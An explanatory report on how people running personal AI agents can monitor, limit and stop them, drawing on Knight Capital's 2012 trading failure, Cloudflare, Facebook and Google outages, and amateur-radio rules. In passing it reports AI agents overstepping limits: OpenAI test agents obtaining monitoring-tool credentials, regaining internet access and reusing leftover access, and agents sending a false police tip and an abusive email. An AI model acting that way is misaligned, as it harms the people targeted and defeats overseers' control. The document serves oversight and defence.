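The laboratories' excuse that they had too much activity to review doesn't apply to someone running a personal agent. An agent that wakes every half hour starts 48 rounds a day, and many of them send nothing to anyone. A day's list of the messages, forms and payments that left the machine may be only a dozen lines, which the operator can read each morning. Someone who did this would have found the false tip the next morning. The list has to come from the record of tool calls, not from the agent's own summary.

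Operators also need to keep old records. Anthropic could find a January incident in August because it still had the transcripts. An operator who deleted logs after 30 days would have lost the evidence of the Philadelphia tip by mid-August. Full transcripts contain much private material, so a reasonable compromise is to delete them after a month or two and keep the short list of outgoing actions for a year.

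OpenAI's 30-minute rule suits a hobbyist even better than OpenAI, provided that software does the pausing. OpenAI had staff on call on July 19 and still took more than five hours to begin stopping its tests. A hobbyist who is asleep may take longer. Suppose an agent is sending four unwanted messages a minute when an alert goes out at 1:00 a.m., and the hobbyist wakes at 7:00. The agent sends 1,440 messages in those six hours. If a separate program pauses the agent after 30 minutes without an answer, the agent sends only 120.

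The program that pauses the agent should keep its credentials where the agent cannot read them, because OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's monitoring tool.

People who run personal agents could easily repeat the mistake of June 27. The responders correctly attributed the alert to a hacking test, but this established only which program was responsible. Similarly, an operator who sees a burst of strange logins and thinks "that's just my agent doing its research" still doesn't know whether the research is harmless.

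After a stop, fixing the known fault may not be enough to make a restart safe. OpenAI blocked the routes it had found, but agents were on the internet again within about a day of the tests resuming. On July 19, agents running on another model also reused access material that earlier agents had left behind. A personal agent's memory files and saved scripts can similarly carry a problem across a restart. The operator should first copy the logs, then replace the agent's keys, read what it has written to its own files, and restart it with fewer permissions.

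Giving notice is in some ways easier for one person, who has no lawyers to consult and no public report to prepare, but it is also easier to skip. Neither Services Australia nor the Philadelphia police appear to have detected the incident themselves, so a hobbyist who kept quiet about something similar might never hear of it again.

The operator should send a first message on the day they discover the problem. It can be short, with details to follow, but it needs to cover what the agent did and when, whether the agent has stopped, and how to reach the operator. OpenAI's email to Services Australia was reasonably informative, but it went unread for a day and a half, so an operator should ask for a reply and try a phone number or a second address if none comes by the next working day. If the agent found a security flaw, the operator should tell the system's owner privately before posting about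 it publicly.

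## Knight Capital, 2012: 45 minutes of automated trading with no way to stop

On August 1, 2012, staff at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, took about 45 minutes to stop a faulty trading program, even though they were awake and at work and could see within minutes that something was wrong. The firm lost more than $460 million. By comparison, OpenAI's responders took more than five hours to begin ending their tests in July 2026.

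The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, investigated the failure. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the SEC's settlement order, traces the failure to software that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

### How one server came to run old code

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges.

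SMARS had once included a feature called Power Peg. A counter added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped Power Peg once the total reached the number the customer wanted. Knight stopped using the feature in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code without testing whether Power Peg still worked. The move disabled the counter, but this did no harm as long as nothing started Power Peg.

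In July 2012, Knight prepared SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, due to begin on August 1. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no setting that determined which code handled an order. Setting the flag to "yes" started the new feature on a server with the new code, but started Power Peg on a server with the old code.

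Knight installed the new code in stages, starting on July 27. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight SMARS servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

When the market opened on August 1, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, and the eighth started Power Peg. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and the server bought 100 at a time, a working counter would have stopped the buying after ten trades, but the server had no working counter and would have kept buying. Another part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS.

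A computer that runs a personal agent also collects leftovers, such as old scripts and disabled scheduled jobs. Deleting them is safer than leaving them in place, because a later change may start them again.

### Ninety-seven emails and 212 orders

The first warning came at 8:01 a.m., before the market opened at 9:30. Some customers had sent flagged orders for early trading, and an internal system began emailing a group of Knight's staff about an error in SMARS, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened.

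Nobody acted on the emails. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Staff also did not use them after the market opened, while searching for the fault that the emails identified.

The operator of a personal agent receives similar messages, such as sign-in warnings and notices of failed card payments. If the agent sorts the operator's inbox, it may archive these messages before anyone reads them. The operator should have them sent to an address that the agent cannot access.

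| Time on August 1 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:01 a.m. | The first warning email goes out |
| 9:30 | The market opens, and senior staff see a large position building up |
| About 9:35 | The New York Stock Exchange calls Knight |
| 9:58 | Trading volume on the exchange peaks |
| About 10:15 | The unwanted orders have ended |

The time of the call comes from a press report quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012). The time of the peak comes from an analysis of trading volume by Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced (2012), in *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch*.

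In those 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of the stocks, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in the other 74.

The trades also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by over 10 percent, so some investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and others got better ones.

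### What a stop at five minutes would have saved

Knight Capital first put its loss at $440 million and later reported $461.1 million, including related costs. Spread evenly over 45 minutes, a loss of $460 million is about $10.2 million a minute. At that rate, stopping the trading after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million.

But the rate was not constant. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues found that trading in all stocks on the exchange was 12 percent above its recent average in the first minute and 116 percent above it in the third. At the peak, 28 minutes after the opening, it was six times greater. If Knight's losses followed roughly the same course, the first five minutes cost less than $51 million, and an early stop would have saved more than the constant-rate estimate.

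The per-minute figure also averages a loss that depended on what happened afterwards, when Knight had to sell the shares and Goldman Sachs agreed to buy them at a discount. A stop at 9:35 would not have undone any trades, but it would have left Knight with far fewer shares to sell.

Knight knew of the problem within five minutes of the opening, because the exchange had called by then. It spent the other 40 minutes deciding what to do and stopping the trading. A faster alarm after the opening could therefore have prevented little of the loss, but someone who read the emails at 8:01 could have prevented all of it.

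### Why the staff did not stop it

Several traders told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that firms like Knight normally have a command that halts trading at once. The SEC did not establish whether Knight had one. It criticized Knight for having no procedures for responding to a serious incident, and said its technical staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Without that guidance, the staff tried to find the fault while SMARS kept trading.

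It is unclear who ended the trading. The SEC says Knight stopped sending the orders, but according to the report quoted by Slashdot, the exchange called several times "before deciding to shut the firm off".

Knight had limits, but they could not stop an order. The unwanted shares built up in an internal account with a $2 million limit. If the positions had grown at an even rate, Knight would have passed that limit in less than a second. The limit was not connected to SMARS, so the orders continued until Knight's positions were more than 3,000 times the limit.

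Knight's main risk-monitoring tool, PMON, showed positions only after the trades had happened. It sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so the person watching had to memorize them. It also fell behind during heavy trading, which made its figures inaccurate. Knight knew how to build something better, because one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they reached a set limit on profit and loss.

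Staff then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Power Peg was still on those servers too, so a flagged order could now start it on any of the eight servers, rather than only on the eighth. The SEC does not say when staff removed the code, so it is unclear how much this contributed to the peak at 9:58.

Going back to the previous version was a reasonable guess, since Knight had just installed new software and this is a common remedy when an update fails. But staff had not confirmed the diagnosis, and they tested the repair on a system that was still trading.

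### Stopping before diagnosing

If Knight had first disconnected SMARS from the exchanges, the same wrong repair would have done no further damage. Staff could have removed the new code, seen that the fault was still there, and tried something else. They would also have had time to read the 97 emails.

Stopping would also have hurt Knight, because customers' orders would have gone unfilled and some customers might have left. But Knight's revenue in the second quarter of 2012 was $289 million, or about $4.6 million per trading day, according to The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012). Closing the whole firm for a day would have cost roughly as much in revenue as Power Peg lost in 27 seconds. Disconnecting would have been the better choice even if the staff had thought there was only a small chance that the orders were wrong.

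The same comparison favours stopping most personal agents, as it did with MJ Rathbun. An operator who sees forty strange emails in the sent folder may want to ask the agent why it wrote them, read its memory file, or correct its instructions. All of this can wait until the agent has stopped. Like Knight's repair, changing a running agent's instructions may replace one fault with another while the emails keep going out.

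Some agents can't safely be stopped at just any moment. An agent stopped halfway through moving files may leave them split between two folders, and one that controls the heating in winter should not leave it off when it stops. The operator of such an agent has to decide beforehand how to stop it safely, for example by having an ordinary thermostat take over the heating.

### What the market access rule requires

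The SEC already had a rule against this kind of failure. Its *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which has applied to brokers since 2011. The document gives the example of a faulty program that places 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the broker takes two minutes to notice, the program will have placed 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

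The rule therefore requires automatic controls that check each order before it reaches an exchange. They must reject orders that would take the broker or a customer over a preset financial limit. They must also reject orders that appear to be mistakes based on their price, size or apparent duplication.

The controls have to count each order when the broker sends it, without waiting for a trade. Otherwise a program could send thousands of orders before the first trades appeared in the total. Some brokers objected that many orders never lead to a trade, so the SEC lets brokers count an order at less than its full value if they have a reasonable model of how often such orders result in trades.

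The broker must also have "direct and exclusive control" of these checks. Before the rule, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name and relied on the customers' assurances that they had suitable controls. The SEC objected that such customers would in effect be policing themselves. A broker may still use another company's software if that company is independent of the customer. It may also let a customer that is a registered broker handle certain regulatory checks.

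The rule does not mention a kill switch. If a limit rejects the next order, finding a switch in time matters less, though staff still have to find the fault.

Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. But the reviewers mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight had already had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote prices in the real market. It fixed that problem but did not ask whether other systems could also send mistaken orders.

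Knight settled the SEC's first case under the rule for $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). Daniel Hawke, an SEC enforcement official, said brokers must ask of each component "what would happen if the component malfunctioned". The operator of a personal agent can ask the same question about each of the agent's tools.

### Which parts suit one person

The rule does not bind people who run personal agents. *Market Access*, from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, explains that the duty falls on the broker. This is true even when an agent trades shares through its owner's brokerage account. The broker's financial limits mainly protect the broker. An agent could lose all of its owner's savings in a series of trades without exceeding those limits, so the owner needs to set a lower one.

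Much of the rule makes little sense for one person. A broker must have written supervisory procedures, a documented annual review and a certificate signed by its chief executive. The SEC estimated that the review and its records would take an average of 60 hours of staff time, though less at small firms. These duties help a firm where one employee may not know what another has done, but a hobbyist would have no one else to certify to.

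Limits are also easier to set on trading because every order has a price and a size. Emails have no such measures, and one cruel or indiscreet email can do more harm than fifty routine ones. A cap on the number of messages would not have stopped MJ Rathbun's first attack on Scott Shambaugh, but an approval step could have.

The cheap part to copy is a small program between the agent and its tools that refuses any action above a limit. It works like a tool that counts deletions, but it can also cap the number of messages per hour or the amount of each payment. A spending cap on the model account works in a similar way, but it limits only the bill. Three details of the rule apply directly to such a program:

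- It should count attempts. A card payment may take days to appear on a statement, and by then the agent could have made many more.
- The agent must not control the limit. Otherwise it is policing itself, like the brokers' customers.
- It should reject duplicates, such as a second payment of the same amount to the same shop within an hour. This will sometimes block a genuine purchase, which the operator can then approve by hand.

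The SEC also suggested comparing the orders that left SMARS with those that had entered it. Even a crude comparison would have shown a problem, because 212 incoming orders had led to millions of outgoing ones. Similarly, if an operator asks an agent to invite 12 people to a party, the program can block a thirteenth invitation.

An operator with several accounts can also borrow the SEC's method for dividing a limit. A broker that allows a customer $1 million across five exchanges may set a limit of $200,000 at each, as long as it does not raise one limit because another has room left. Someone who wants an agent to spend no more than a total of $100 a month across four shops can set a monthly limit of $25 at each, without software to add up the spending. The drawback is that the agent cannot make a single $40 purchase.

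Limits also weaken over time. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists common failings among brokers, including limits set at unreasonable levels and temporary increases that firms do not reverse. A hobbyist could easily make the second mistake by raising a payment limit to buy a flight and forgetting to lower it. An increase that expires after a day avoids this.

FINRA also recommends testing whether the blocks work. For a personal agent, this takes a few minutes. The operator sets the message limit to one, asks the agent to send two messages to the operator's own address, and checks that only one arrives.

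## How site reliability engineers detect and stop failures, and three outages that tested them

Knight Capital's staff did not read the emails that identified the fault, and they had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Site reliability engineering (SRE) has established practices for both problems. Google developed many of them and has published them in free handbooks. These practices assume a team that takes turns being on call, so someone running one agent alone has to adapt some and drop others. Outages at Cloudflare, Facebook and Google show which practices matter most when a large system fails.

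### Which alerts should wake a person

Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* separates symptoms, which users experience, from causes, which explain them. A web page that returns an error is a symptom, and a database that refuses connections is one possible cause. Google advises spending much more effort on catching symptoms than causes. Nobody can list every cause in advance, but a check that loads the page the way a customer does will fail whatever the cause.

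For a personal agent, a symptom might be an unwanted email to a friend or an invoice that never arrived. The cause might be a lost instruction, an altered memory file or an expired key. An operator who watches only the memory file will miss the other two causes.

A page is an alert that interrupts someone at any hour. Under Google's guidelines, a page must be urgent, and the recipient must be able to act on it. If the response is always the same, software should carry it out. Less urgent problems go into a queue for the next working day.

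These rules came from experience with too many alerts. The team that ran Bigtable, one of Google's databases, once received so many emails and pages that it spent much of its time sorting them and often missed the problems that affected users. It turned off the email alerts and temporarily loosened the target that triggered pages, which gave it time to repair the underlying faults. A hobbyist whose agent reports every heartbeat will probably mute the chat and then miss the report of a real failure.

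Google advises that, outside narrow security checks, an alert should never go off just because "something seems a bit weird". This rule suits personal agents less well than websites, where odd readings are common and a visitor can usually reload a failed page. An agent with a payment card can do lasting harm in one step, and the money is gone by the time a symptom appears. OpenAI's staff also had an alert about merely unusual activity two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. An operator can reasonably set alerts for a few rare events, such as a first payment to a new recipient, and require approval for anything irreversible.

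### A burn-rate alert with numbers

Google's *Alerting on SLOs* explains how to decide when errors are frequent enough to wake someone. A service level objective (SLO) is a target for the share of requests that succeed, such as 99.9% over 30 days. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget. A service that handles a million requests in 30 days can fail 1,000 of them and still meet the target.

The obvious alert goes off whenever more than 0.1% of requests fail over ten minutes. It could do so 144 times a day while the service still met its monthly target. Google therefore measures how fast the service is using up its budget:

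burn rate = actual error rate ÷ error rate the target allows

The budget lasts 30 days at a burn rate of 1 and three days at a burn rate of 10. Google suggests paging someone when a service uses 2% of its budget in an hour. Since 30 days contain 720 hours, this threshold is a burn rate of 0.02 × 720 = 14.4, or an error rate of 1.44%. For the service with a million requests, that is about 20 failures in an hour.

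If every request fails, the hourly average passes 1.44% after 52 seconds. If 15% fail, it takes almost six minutes. The alert also requires an error rate above 1.44% over the last five minutes, so it stops soon after the fault does rather than up to an hour later. A second rule pages someone when errors use 5% of the budget in six hours, and a third adds a task to the queue when they use 10% in three days. These rules catch slower faults without paging anyone for trivial ones.

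The method works badly for services with little traffic, as Google acknowledges. At ten requests an hour, a single failure uses 13.9% of the monthly error budget and pages someone at once. A personal agent may do even less. If it sends ten emails a day, a 99.9% target allows 0.3 bad emails a month.

Google's suggestions for services with little traffic include sending artificial requests, counting related services together, and making each failure less harmful. An operator can adapt all three. The agent can send a daily test message to the operator's address. The operator can keep a single count of every action they had to undo across email, calendar and shopping. A ten-minute delay on outgoing mail can give the operator time to cancel a mistaken message.

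A budget for such an agent might allow three actions a month that have to be undone, with an automatic pause after two in one day. The exact numbers matter less than choosing them beforehand. Serious harms don't belong in the budget, because 299 harmless emails don't make up for one that humiliates somebody.

### Ending the harm before finding the cause

When an alert turns out to be real, site reliability engineers try to stop the harm before they work out its cause. They prepare remedies that work against many causes, such as rolling back to an earlier version, redirecting traffic away from a faulty data centre, or switching off a feature. The operator of a personal agent can similarly restore last week's instruction files, block the timers and messages that start new runs, or disable one tool.

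General remedies can also do damage, as Knight's rollback did. In *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, Walcer, Guliani and colleagues describe a 15-minute YouTube outage in 2016. Google's engineers tried to fix it by dropping some of the system's load, but this caused further failures instead. Walcer and colleagues conclude that a remedy's risk should be proportionate to the outage's severity, and that staff should test the remedy before an emergency. For most personal agents, a full stop is the least risky remedy because few people depend on the agent. Restoring old files is riskier because it may bring back an old mistake.

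Walcer and colleagues recommend that every service have a "big red button", a simple action that reverses or shuts down whatever caused the trouble, and that engineers know what it is before they make a risky change. Google once narrowly avoided a major outage because the engineer who had submitted a faulty change unplugged their desktop computer before the change could spread. This worked only because the change had not yet left the computer, so unplugging a home computer would not stop an agent that runs on a rented server.

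SRE teams also put one person in charge of each incident, so that engineers do not make conflicting repairs and everyone knows who decides. A lone operator fills every role, so the order of the work matters more. Stopping the agent comes first, then warning anyone still at risk, and then investigating. If two people in a household can control the agent, they can agree that only the person who stopped it may restart it.

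### Cloudflare, July 2019: staff locked out of the off switch

Cloudflare runs a network that delivers other companies' websites and filters out attacks. On July 2, 2019, a new rule in its web application firewall, which blocks malicious requests, overloaded its servers around the world. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) traces the overload to a badly written search pattern. Engineers had released the rule in a test mode that blocked nothing, but the servers still had to run it. Cloudflare normally released software in stages, but it sent firewall rules everywhere within seconds to respond quickly to new attacks.

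| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13:42 | The rule goes out worldwide |
| 13:45 | A test that checks the firewall from outside fails and pages staff |
| 14:00 | Staff identify the firewall as the source of the problem |
| 14:02 | Someone proposes switching off the firewall worldwide |
| 14:07 | A team member switches it off |
| 14:09 | Traffic returns to normal |
| 14:52 | Staff turn the repaired firewall back on |

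The 27-minute outage divides into 3 minutes to detect the problem, 17 to decide what to do and 7 to stop it. Staff at first suspected an attack, which took up some of the 17 minutes. They could act before finding the faulty pattern because the switch turned off the whole firewall. When someone proposed using it, the team looked to Graham-Cumming, the chief technology officer at the time, for a decision.

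Cloudflare's staff spent five of the last seven minutes reaching the switch. They logged in to their control panel through Cloudflare's own login service, which was down, so they had to use a bypass that few of them had practised. Some had also lost access without knowing it, because a security feature disabled the credentials of people who rarely used the panel. Such a feature is most likely to lock people out of emergency tools, because they rarely use them.

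The fallback would have been slower still, since the plan for rolling back the rule required running the complete build process twice.

Switching off the firewall left customers without it for 45 minutes, although Cloudflare's other defences kept working. Staff used the time to test their diagnosis and repair in one city, after moving paying customers' traffic away from it.

### Facebook, October 2021: no remote way in

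On October 4, 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for almost six hours. According to Facebook (2021), a maintenance command meant to measure spare capacity disconnected the network that links the company's data centres. Facebook had a tool for blocking dangerous commands, but a bug prevented it from blocking this one.

A safety feature then made the outage worse. Facebook's name servers, which give other computers the addresses of its sites, withdraw from the internet if they cannot reach the data centres. This normally takes one faulty location out of service, but this time every location lost contact at once, so they all withdrew even though the servers still worked.

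Facebook's account gives no clock times, so the timeline comes from outsiders. *The Router Change That Deleted Facebook* (2026) reports that Cloudflare saw a burst of changes to Facebook's routes at about 15:40 UTC. By 15:51, Cloudflare had opened an incident because lookups of facebook.com were failing, and by 15:58, the routes to important name servers were gone. Engineering Playbook's *Facebook 2021*, an anonymous and weaker source, puts the start of the recovery at around 21:00. Without Facebook's internal times, outsiders can't tell how much of the delay was spent diagnosing the problem rather than getting access to fix it.

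Access was clearly a large part of the problem at Facebook. Both the normal network and the separate emergency network were down, and the loss of the name servers broke many of the tools engineers would have used to investigate. Facebook had to send people to the data centres, which it had designed to be hard to enter, with equipment that is hard to modify even from inside. Engineers could confirm the fault and reconnect the network only after that.

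Facebook considers this trade-off worthwhile for better day-to-day security. That is probably right for a company that stores billions of people's data, but a hobbyist can often avoid the trade-off. Two-factor login protects an operator's accounts, but it locks the operator out if the codes go to a lost phone or to a mailbox the agent has filled with junk. Printed backup codes in a drawer keep most of the security and let the operator back in, at least when the operator is at home.

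The restart went much better. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and restoring everything at once could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Facebook had long run "storm" drills, in which it took a whole data centre or region offline on purpose, so its engineers knew how to bring the load back gradually, and they did so without further system-wide failures. But Facebook had never run a drill in which the whole network between the data centres was down, and its staff were slow to deal with that part of the outage.

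The name server example also illustrates a risk of dead man's switches. If a script shuts down a rented server whenever an outside monitor loses contact with it, a network fault would trigger a shutdown that also cuts the operator off from the agent's logs. Pausing only the gateway would stop the agent but leave the operator with access to the server.

### Google Cloud, June 2025: a red button and a slow restart

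On June 12, 2025, code failed in Service Control, the Google system that checks whether each request to Google's cloud services has permission and is within its quota. Google had already prepared a "red button" to shut that code off. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Ventrata, a Google customer, reprints Google's full incident report.

On May 29, Google had added code for a new kind of quota check, along with a button to turn the check off. It released the code region by region, but the gradual rollout did not expose the bug because no policy yet used the new check. Then a policy with blank fields reached every region within seconds. The new code could not handle the blanks, so Service Control crashed repeatedly around the world.

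| Time from the start | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 (about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time) | The faulty policy enters the system |
| Within 2 minutes | Engineers are working on the incident |
| Within 10 minutes | They find the cause and begin preparing the red button |
| About 25 minutes | The button is ready to roll out |
| Within 40 minutes | It has reached every region, and smaller regions begin to recover |
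| About 1 hour | Google posts its first public notice |
| About 2 hours | Every region except us-central1 has recovered |
| About 3 hours | us-central1 recovers |

The last two times come from an early summary by Google (2025).

The button worked, but engineers needed about 15 minutes to get it ready and up to 15 more to roll it out. It also turned off only one part of the system, so they had to know which part was at fault before using it. Cloudflare's switch turned off the whole firewall, so it required less diagnosis. A control that cuts off all of a personal agent's tools has the same advantage.

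In us-central1, one of Google's larger regions, the repair caused a second problem when many copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded the database they all read from. Google had not built in randomized exponential backoff, in which a program waits before retrying, doubles the wait after each failure, and adds a random delay so that the copies do not all retry at once. Engineers had to slow the restarts by hand and move some of the load to other databases.

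Even a single agent can build up a backlog. After a day's pause, it may process all its waiting messages and missed jobs at once, including the job that caused the trouble. It is safer to turn the jobs back on one at a time and check the result of each.

Google took an hour to post its first public notice because the outage had also taken down its status page. Some customers got no warning from their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud. Walcer and colleagues describe a similar problem in February 2017, when a failure logged millions of people out of their Google accounts and teams could not rely on Google Hangouts and Google Meet to coordinate the repair as planned. They recommend backup channels that do not depend on the failing service. For a personal agent, this means alerts should not travel through the gateway.

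### Cloudflare's kill switches in 2025

On November 18, 2025, Cloudflare had its worst outage since 2019. A database change doubled the size of a file used to recognise bots. The file then exceeded a fixed limit in the software that handles traffic, and the software crashed (Prince, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*).

The first errors reached customers at 11:28 UTC, and an automated test caught them at 11:31. Diagnosis took much longer. The system produced a new file every five minutes, and at first only some of the files were bad, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's systems, also happened to go down, and some staff suspected an attack. At 13:05, staff reduced the damage by routing two services around the failing software. By 13:37, they were confident that the file was responsible, but they did not stop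 distributing it until 14:24. Most traffic was flowing again at 14:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

Prince listed "more global kill switches for features" among the remedies. A switch that turned off only the bot detection might have shortened the outage by most of the 53 minutes between 13:37 and 14:30, and by more if staff had tried it as soon as they suspected bot detection.

Seventeen days later, an existing kill switch caused an outage. Cloudflare (2025) reports that on December 5 its staff used the switch to disable the rules behind an internal testing tool they did not need at the time. They followed the written procedure, and the switch had worked several times before, but nobody had used it on this type of rule, which runs another set of rules. The switch correctly skipped the rule, but other code then tried to read the rule's result, which did not exist, and failed.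 The outage began at 08:47 and lasted 25 minutes, affecting customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) describes the outage as a failure caused by a system meant to improve reliability.

A stop control that passes a test on one kind of work may therefore still fail on another. For example, testing OpenClaw's chat stop on a conversation doesn't show whether it would stop a scheduled job.

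Cloudflare (2026) acknowledges that in both 2025 outages, security controls again kept its staff from tools they needed. After the 2019 outage, the company had planned an emergency way to move its customer dashboard off its own network, yet in November 2025 most customers could not log in to the dashboard. By spring 2026, Cloudflare had built backup login routes for 18 important services, and on April 7, more than 200 employees took part in a drill. These are the right repairs, but only another large failure will show whether they are enough.

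### Stop controls that are independent and tested

The outages support the rule that a shutdown control must not depend on the thing it shuts down, and that its users must have tried it before they need it. Cloudflare's switch broke both parts of the rule in 2019, since it was behind the failed network and staff had barely practised the bypass. Facebook's emergency network was supposed to be independent, but it went down too. Google's button was independent enough to work, but Google had not prepared for the restart that followed.

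This evidence comes from the companies' own accounts, and companies write long postmortems about failures, not about switches that worked. The cases therefore show how stop controls fail but not how often. Even without a failure rate, there is a good reason to keep a stop control independent of the system it stops: a control that fails along with the system is unavailable when someone is likely to need it.

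An operator can check whether a stop control is independent by listing everything it requires. Revoking the agent's access to a mailbox from a phone might require a charged phone, a data connection, the password and a login code. If the password is in a file on the agent's machine, or the code arrives in that mailbox, the control is not independent. Since Facebook's backup failed along with its main network, it is also wise to have two stop methods with little in common.

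### Postmortems without blame

After a serious incident, SRE teams write a postmortem, an account of the timeline, the causes and the changes that will follow. A blameless postmortem describes what people did and what they knew at the time, without treating one person's mistake as the whole explanation. People who expect punishment have a reason to leave out details, including ones that might prevent the next failure.

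Graham-Cumming's account of the July 2019 outage lists eleven contributing causes, only one of which is that an engineer wrote a bad pattern. Weeks earlier, another change had accidentally removed a protection against excessive computing. The tests did not measure computing time, and the release procedure allowed a non-urgent rule to go everywhere at once. Dismissing the engineer would not have fixed the missing protection, the tests or the release procedure. Cloudflare restored the protection and inspected all 3,868 of its managed firewall rules for similar patterns. Nash (2022) argues in *Tales from the VOID* that looking for a single root cause can make people less willing to admit mistakes.

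An operator who works alone has no manager to fear, but can still write a useless postmortem, usually one that ends with a promise to be more careful. It is more useful to ask what would have caught the mistake even if the operator had been no more careful, and to set a deadline for each repair. Cloudflare's dashboard shows that a good intention can still be unfulfilled after six years.

Blamelessness is a rule for colleagues trying to learn from each other, and it does not excuse the operator from responsibility to outsiders. Someone who has received an abusive email from an agent deserves a plain apology rather than a list of contributing causes.

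### Why average repair times mislead

Many companies judge their incident response by mean time to repair (MTTR), the average length of their incidents. Dark Reading reports that the measure came from manufacturing, where it described how long it took to fix broken physical parts, which wore out in fairly predictable ways. Courtney Nash, who studies software incidents, considers MTTR unsuitable for complex software systems.

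Her evidence comes from the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), a collection of public incident reports. The first VOID report, in 2021, covered 1,803 incident reports from 598 organizations, according to ITOps Times. By the second, Verica had analysed nearly 10,000 incidents. Many were short and a few were very long, and the long ones pull the mean far above the length of a typical incident.

Suppose an operator has five incidents in a year, lasting 4, 6, 7, 9 and 540 minutes, the longest of them overnight. The mean is 113 minutes, which is far from the length of any of the incidents. If the next year has the same four short incidents and no long one, the mean falls to 6.5 minutes. The operator may credit the new alerts for the drop, even though it was due to luck.

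The median (middle value) is 7 minutes and much more stable, but it does not reflect the night that accounts for 95% of the total time. An operator with so few incidents does better to list them all, longest first.

The lengths of the outages are uncertain. Google's early summary of the June 2025 outage gives 3 hours, while its full report gives up to about 2 hours and 40 minutes for the slowest region. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025), a record from an outage-tracking service, gives 7 hours and 27 minutes. Cloudflare described its November outage as lasting about 2 hours and 10 minutes, but its own timeline shows more than three hours between the first errors and the main repair. Each figure may be reasonable under some definition of when an outage ends, but it isn't useful to average figures that rely on different definitions.

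### What one operator can measure

Class Central, in its listing for Nash's talk, mentions near misses, service level objectives and the effort of coordinating people as better sources of information. A lone operator has nobody to coordinate but can use the other two, and can also run a full test of the stop, which large companies find harder to do.

For this test, the operator has the agent send a numbered message to the operator's own address every minute, then gives the stop command and notes which message arrives last. This measures, from outside the agent, how long it takes to stop. The operator should run the test once as a chat task and once as a scheduled job, and at least once from a phone away from home. The results are easier to compare than those from real incidents because the task is the same each time. A failure caused by an expired login matters most, followed by the slowest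 result and then the average.

The operator can also calculate the worst case before an incident happens. If nobody checks the agent for nine hours at night and a limit allows five messages an hour, a faulty agent can send up to 45 messages before morning. If that is too many, the operator can lower the limit or add an alert. Either change reduces the worst case immediately, whereas an average of past incidents might take years to show the effect.

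Near misses provide more data than incidents do. Whenever a limit blocks an action or the operator refuses an approval, it helps to record what the agent was trying to do. For mistakes that got through, it helps to record who noticed first. If it was usually a friend or a shop, the alerts are set up for the wrong things, even if the operator responded quickly once told.

Finally, the operator can track the share of alerts that called for action, which is similar to a measure Google calls precision. If three of twelve alerts in a month called for action, the share is 25%, and an operator who is woken nine times for nothing will soon start ignoring the phone. Alerts like those nine can go into a morning summary instead. Precision doesn't count harms that set off no alert, so the operator still has to look for those in the agent's outgoing messages and payments.

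## Amateur radio and Wikipedia bots: rules for hobbyists who run unattended machines

Cloudflare, Facebook and Google can pay people to be on call at night, but amateurs who leave a machine running have to manage without that. US radio amateurs who run unattended transmitters and volunteers who run bots that edit Wikipedia have done so under written rules for many years. The radio rules are law, while Wikipedia's are community rules.

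### A responsible person for every transmitter

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates amateur radio in the United States under Part 97 of its rules, which eCFR's *Amateur Radio Service* (2023) reproduces in full. Every station must have a control operator while it is transmitting, who must keep it operating properly, even from a distance. If someone else holds the station's licence, both people are responsible.

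Amateur radio stations can be controlled in three ways, according to FindLaw's *Station control*. Under local control, the operator works the station directly. Under remote control, the operator is elsewhere and uses a radio or wire link, but must still be at the controls. Under automatic control, the operator can be away or asleep. Any station may use local or remote control, but only the types named in Part 97 may run automatically, such as repeaters, which pick up weak signals and retransmit them.

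By this classification, a personal agent is under remote control while its owner follows its work on a phone, and under automatic control once the owner falls asleep. An owner can copy the FCC's restriction by deciding which tasks may run unattended. For example, the agent might be allowed to sort mail overnight but not to write to strangers until the owner wakes up.

### Three minutes after the link fails

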